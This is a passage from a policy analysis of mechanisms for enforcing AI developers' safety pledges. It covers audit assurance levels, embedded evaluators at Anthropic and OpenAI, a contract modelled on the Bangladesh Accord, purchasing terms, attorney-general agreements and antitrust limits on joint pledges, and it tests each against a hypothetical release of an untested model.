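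In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. All three state laws mainly cover those subjects, although a state could argue that the ban on "new" obligations does not affect statutes it has already passed.

That threat has receded for now. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn the clause into a floor, leaving more protective state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not yet released the full text. Democrats also won both chambers in the November elections, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), which makes a law that overrides all state rules less likely.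 The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, and Trump could veto it.

If the federal act set a floor, a court or agency would have to decide which state rules are "more protective". Illinois could point to its audits if the federal act required none. If the federal act required developers to publish frameworks but not to follow them, California's law would protect the public better. In the test case, people could see from the published framework what the developer had promised, but the Attorney General could act on a broken promise only because California also requires compliance. California would still have a harder case to make than Illinois, because a developer could argue that the two laws protect the public equally well.

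## Audits, contracts and other mechanisms proposed to enforce pledges

California's Attorney General can act on a developer's breach of its safety framework only after learning of it, and the developer has most of the evidence. People who want developers to keep voluntary pledges have therefore put much of their effort into verification.

### Frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outsiders audit AI developers much as accountants audit company finances. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards. They would examine the whole company, including its information security, the models it uses only internally and how managers decide on releases.

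Audits differ in how far outsiders can rely on them, so the proposal sorts them into four "AI Assurance Levels".

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor may still miss | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from outside, and a few internal documents | Gaps between paperwork and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
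| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's inner workings, test logs, records of decisions and incidents, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Everything, including computing hardware and unannounced inspections | Very little, if it works as intended | Possibly late 2027 |

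The test case calls for at least the second level of audit. At the first level, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them, so a developer that wrongly scored its model just below X would probably go undetected. At the second, they repeat a sample of the company's own capability tests. One sample conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for this level is "the release gate was followed for this deployment", which is what an outsider would want to know in the test case.

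Illinois will require a yearly audit, while the January proposal would require new reviews after new releases and serious incidents. Under the proposal, an audit's conclusions would also lapse once their main assumptions stopped being true.

An auditor can report a breach but cannot fine the developer or stop a release. Brundage and colleagues rely on insurers and government buyers to give companies a reason to care about an audit's findings. They also recommend a body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That power would not extend to developers that ignore an audit's findings.

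Several contributors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI developers and so would gain influence if the proposal succeeded. The contributors openly acknowledge, though, that the lower levels prove little.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, who spoke of "employee-like access", promised that OpenAI would do the same.

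The two companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control the reports. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two unnamed people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

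Anthropic's terms with METR, announced on 15 October, fulfilled most of Amodei's pledge. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

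METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier see less but can publish without permission, while those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish.

Some evidence suggests that METR will use its freedom. In May, before it had this access, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of the risks from automated AI research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, partly for its sample size and the way the company framed the questions.

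OpenAI announced its own programme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can receive source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

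The access is narrower than Altman's phrase suggested. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

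Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI for embedding evaluators voluntarily but finds it has not met Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord and omitted Altman's pledge. A company that has made several promises on one subject can present the weakest as the standard for judging its conduct.

If a developer cuts off access, the evaluator can complain publicly or leave. It could perhaps sue for breach of its agreement, but an evaluator that charges no fee would struggle to show a financial loss. The FTC or a state attorney general could treat a false claim of "employee-like access" as deception. In the test case, an embedded evaluator would probably see the release coming, which no one else outside the company could do, but the reported terms would not let it stop the release.

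Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

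### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress responded by making a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor, and by banning the auditor from selling that company many other services.

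Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator would fit badly with the second rule. It selected Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and will itself pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that evaluators had opposed such commercial ties in an open letter.

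METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers have given it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs developers to invite it back. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. According to Reuters, this concern affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, although they stood by their findings. Paying evaluators from an independent fund would not solve this problem, because developers would still decide whether to let them in.

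It also matters who reads the findings first. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the developer's own board. OpenAI's September principles ask assessors to allow time for fixing problems before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it would also let a developer that had broken a promise arrange a late test or rewrite its policy before the public heard about it.

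California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. The Attorney General could withdraw a designation, for example from an organisation that had lost its independence. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. A developer that broke the certifier's rules would risk losing both its certificate and that protection. The injured stranger in the test case might do worse under this arrangement, because a wrongly granted certificate could help the developer defend the claim. Certifiers competing for developers' business would also have a reason to be lenient.

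AB 1405, a narrower bill, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain AI audits, and would have let the public report misconduct by auditors. It would not have required developers to hire auditors or act on their findings. Neither bill became law in 2025.

### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors working for Western buyers had inspected factories in the building without warning about its structure. Many brands that bought clothes in Bangladesh had voluntary codes of conduct.

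Within weeks, brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract. More than 200 companies eventually joined. The union signatories were two global federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, and Bangladeshi unions. Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, which appointed the chief safety inspector and had a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The companies paid for the scheme in proportion to how much clothing they bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each, but did not control the choice of inspector.

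Engineers inspected about 1,600 factories for fire, electrical and structural hazards, and the Accord published their reports with a repair plan for each factory. Each brand had to make sure its suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any supplier that refused to make them.

The arbitration clause made these duties enforceable. If a brand failed to meet them, a union could complain to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

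The unions used the clause twice, both times in 2016, to bring cases against brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the two brands, whose names stayed secret, had not made their suppliers fix hazards on time or helped to pay for the repairs. The arbitrators allowed the claims to proceed in 2017, and both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers. By 2018 factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards found in the first inspections, though many were behind schedule.

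No arbitrator decided whether the two brands had broken the contract. Still, no AI safety pledge has led to a comparable payment. Walmart and Gap declined to sign the contract and set up their own inspection scheme, which gave unions no similar right to take a company to arbitration.

An AI version could contain the promise from the test case almost unchanged. The developer would agree with another party not to release any model above threshold X until an evaluator appointed by a joint committee had tested it. Twenty-one days is too long to wait once a model is out, so the contract would also need an emergency arbitrator who could order the developer to hold a release. Some arbitration institutions already offer to appoint one within days.

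### Who could play the unions' part

The unions represented people whom a breach could kill, had members inside the factories, and had money that did not come from the brands, a combination that no organisation in AI has.

Employees of AI developers know the most, but few belong to a union. Many own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed, and a dangerous model mostly threatens people outside the company. Evaluators have the expertise, but other laboratories might never let in an evaluator that took a developer to arbitration, so evaluators are better suited to inspecting developers than to bringing cases against them.

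Large customers, such as a group of hospitals, have the money and lawyers to insist on the testing promise as a condition of buying. If the developer broke it, though, they might settle for a discount. A government testing body could act for the public, but its priorities may change after an election.

The party best suited to enforce a pledge is probably a nonprofit created for the purpose. It would need several years of funding that the developer could not withdraw, and a contractual right to see the evaluator's full report. The Accord also separated inspection from enforcement, since its engineers inspected and the unions sued. Members of the public would still depend on the nonprofit to act for them, as garment workers depended on their unions.

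Persuading a developer to sign would be harder than drafting the contract. The clothing brands signed while newspapers were printing photographs of the dead and campaigners were naming the companies involved. The AI incidents of 2026 brought investigations and lawsuits, but no developer is known to have signed an agreement of this kind.

### Promises with money attached

Some developers might accept a binding promise if its cost lay far in the future. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, a contract in which a developer promises to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, for example profits above 1 per cent of world economic output. That threshold is now more than a trillion dollars a year, so signing would cost most companies almost nothing. A trust or other recipient named in the contract could sue for the money, and accountants could check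 the profits. No major developer is known to have adopted the clause.

The Windfall Clause deals with sharing wealth and would not affect the release of an untested model. But a developer could use the same approach for safety by agreeing to pay a research fund $500 million if it releases a model above a set threshold without an outside test. American courts enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to measure, but not if it merely punishes the breach. The drafters would therefore have to tie the figure to the harm an untested model might do.

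Governments can create financial incentives more directly, because they buy AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend putting audit requirements into public purchasing, with the strictest ones in fields such as health and defence. In a July 2025 order on political bias in AI, President Trump told federal agencies to include principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in new contracts for language models. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these principles, the supplier pays the cost of removing the model. An agency could write a similar term requiring outside tests.

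The term would have to cover every model the developer releases above X. Otherwise the developer could sell the agency a tested model and release an untested one to everyone else.

The purchasing agency would check compliance and could end the contract. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly conceals a breach while billing the government may owe three times the government's loss. Anyone with evidence can start such a case on the government's behalf and usually receives between 15 and 30 per cent of the proceeds, so an employee who knew that no outsider had tested the model would have a reason to come forward. The breach must be material, however, and the Supreme Court held in 2016 that if officials keep paying when they know of a violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement did not matter to them. If an agency knowingly kept paying after one untested release, a claim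 over a later one would be harder to win.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also has a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have opposed the plan in court, but both agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

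The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments Attorney General Kathy Jennings obtained. OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control of the new company. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.

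OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) contains similar terms and resembles a contract much more than any other AI safety pledge does. The Attorney General gave up his objection in return for OpenAI's representations. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before certain changes to its mission or control, and advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's powers.

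In Delaware, the Attorney General legally represents the beneficiaries of a charity, and for OpenAI those are "all of humanity". This settles who may sue, a question that defeats most claims based on a promise to the public. But the public has to rely on the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Economic Security Project reported that a coalition had asked California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to examine whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments, but the coalition could not itself enforce the memorandum.

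If the developer in the test case were OpenAI, these agreements would be of limited help, because they give the committee authority to stop a release but do not specify when it must. If the committee met, considered only the mission and allowed the release of the untested model, it would probably not have breached the agreements. California would have a good case if the company released the model against the committee's decision, or took away the committee's powers without telling the state. The memorandum sets no penalty, so the court would have to decide on a remedy.

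On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in the same San Francisco court over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Its two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not breach of the memorandum. One likely reason is that the memorandum mostly covers who makes decisions at OpenAI, while the lawsuit is about what happened during tests.

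California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show how a court treats AI safety promises under consumer law, because the state calls the company's promises deceptive. The state wants court orders, any profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the state singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

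### The antitrust objection

Any developer may decide on its own to delay a model, but an agreement among competitors to do so can violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn a bare agreement between rivals to limit output without examining its effects in detail. If six developers agreed in March that none of them would release a better model before September, the result would be the same as under a cartel, because customers would wait half a year for it and might pay more for the old ones in the meantime. The law allows prison sentences for individuals and fines of up to $100 million for companies, and injured customers or competitors can sue for three times their losses.

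A safety motive is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price because it thought low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this justification. The Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, and anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in a particular industry has to persuade Congress. Developers who say that racing one another produces unsafe models are making almost the same argument as the engineers.

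The President's signature on the accord does not protect the companies either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices. The companies argued that federal officials had known about the scheme, but the Court said that tacit approval gave them no immunity.

Agreements between rivals deserve suspicion because rivals can also agree to be less safe. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting the allegation and promised not to restrain competition in developing such devices.

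Antitrust law still permits much cooperation on safety. Developers may jointly ask Congress to require outside tests, because the law protects joint petitions to the government. They may also agree on how to test models, as long as each developer decides for itself when to release its own. Courts generally weigh the benefits of a common standard against its effects on competition, and a standard can improve competition by giving buyers more information about a product.

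A joint promise not to release any model above a given threshold until an outsider has tested it falls between a testing standard and an agreed delay. The promise is fairly easy to defend if a test takes two weeks and any qualified evaluator can do it. But if the signatories employ nearly all the qualified evaluators, they could keep a newcomer waiting for months. In a similar case in 1982, the Supreme Court held an engineering society liable after people connected with one manufacturer had used the society's boiler safety code to make a competitor's device look dangerous.

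The objection matters most for conditional pledges, such as Anthropic's position that any slowdown must involve the whole industry. A developer can announce this view, but if its rivals reply that they accept, the exchange may count as an agreement. Signing a separate contract with a nonprofit reduces the risk, unless each developer's contract takes effect only once the others have signed.

Developers have asked for an antitrust exemption that would let them agree on limits to AI development. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and this exemption. His doubts matter because the FTC and the Justice Department both enforce competition law.

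The two requests are compatible, since a company might sincerely want a law and, until Congress passes one, permission to cooperate. But Ferguson has a point about incentives. Agreed limits would spare the leading developers a very expensive race and, if the limits also bound smaller companies, would help the leaders stay ahead.

A narrower exemption would address some of his concern. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which includes some civil emergencies. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, but a federal official must attend their meetings, and the Attorney General and the FTC's chairman monitor the arrangement. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An exemption for AI could work the same way, cover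 only outside testing, exclude discussion of prices or customers, and expire after two years. It would make a joint pledge lawful, but the signatories would still need a contract to make it enforceable.

If Congress required the test, developers would not need an exemption, because each would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals.

### The mechanisms in the test case

The table assumes that each mechanism was in place before the developer released its untested model.

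| Mechanism | Who checks | Who can act on the breach | Sanction | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI audit, level 2 | Accredited auditor | Nobody directly, though insurers and buyers may react | Critical report | Proposed in this form |
| Embedded evaluator | Evaluator working inside the developer | The evaluator | Publicity, or the evaluator's departure | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
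| SB 813 | Certifier designated by the state | The certifier | Loss of the certificate and its legal protection | Not enacted in 2025 |
| AB 1405 | Nobody checks the developer | State agency, against auditors only | None for the developer | Not enacted in 2025 |
| Contract modelled on the Bangladesh Accord | Inspector appointed by a joint committee | The other party to the contract | Arbitration award, or an emergency order to hold the release | Not for AI |
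| Windfall Clause | Accountants, who check profits | The named recipient, if profits go unpaid | None for an untested release | Proposed |
| Government purchasing term | Purchasing agency | The agency, the Justice Department or a whistleblower | Loss of the contract, and triple damages for knowingly false claims | The powers exist, but no general testing term is known |
| Attorney-general agreements | OpenAI's safety committee | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Court order, if the release also broke a term | Yes, for OpenAI only |
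| Joint pledge under an antitrust exemption | Evaluator named in the pledge | The other signatories, if they made it a contract | Whatever the contract provides | Developers have asked for the exemption |
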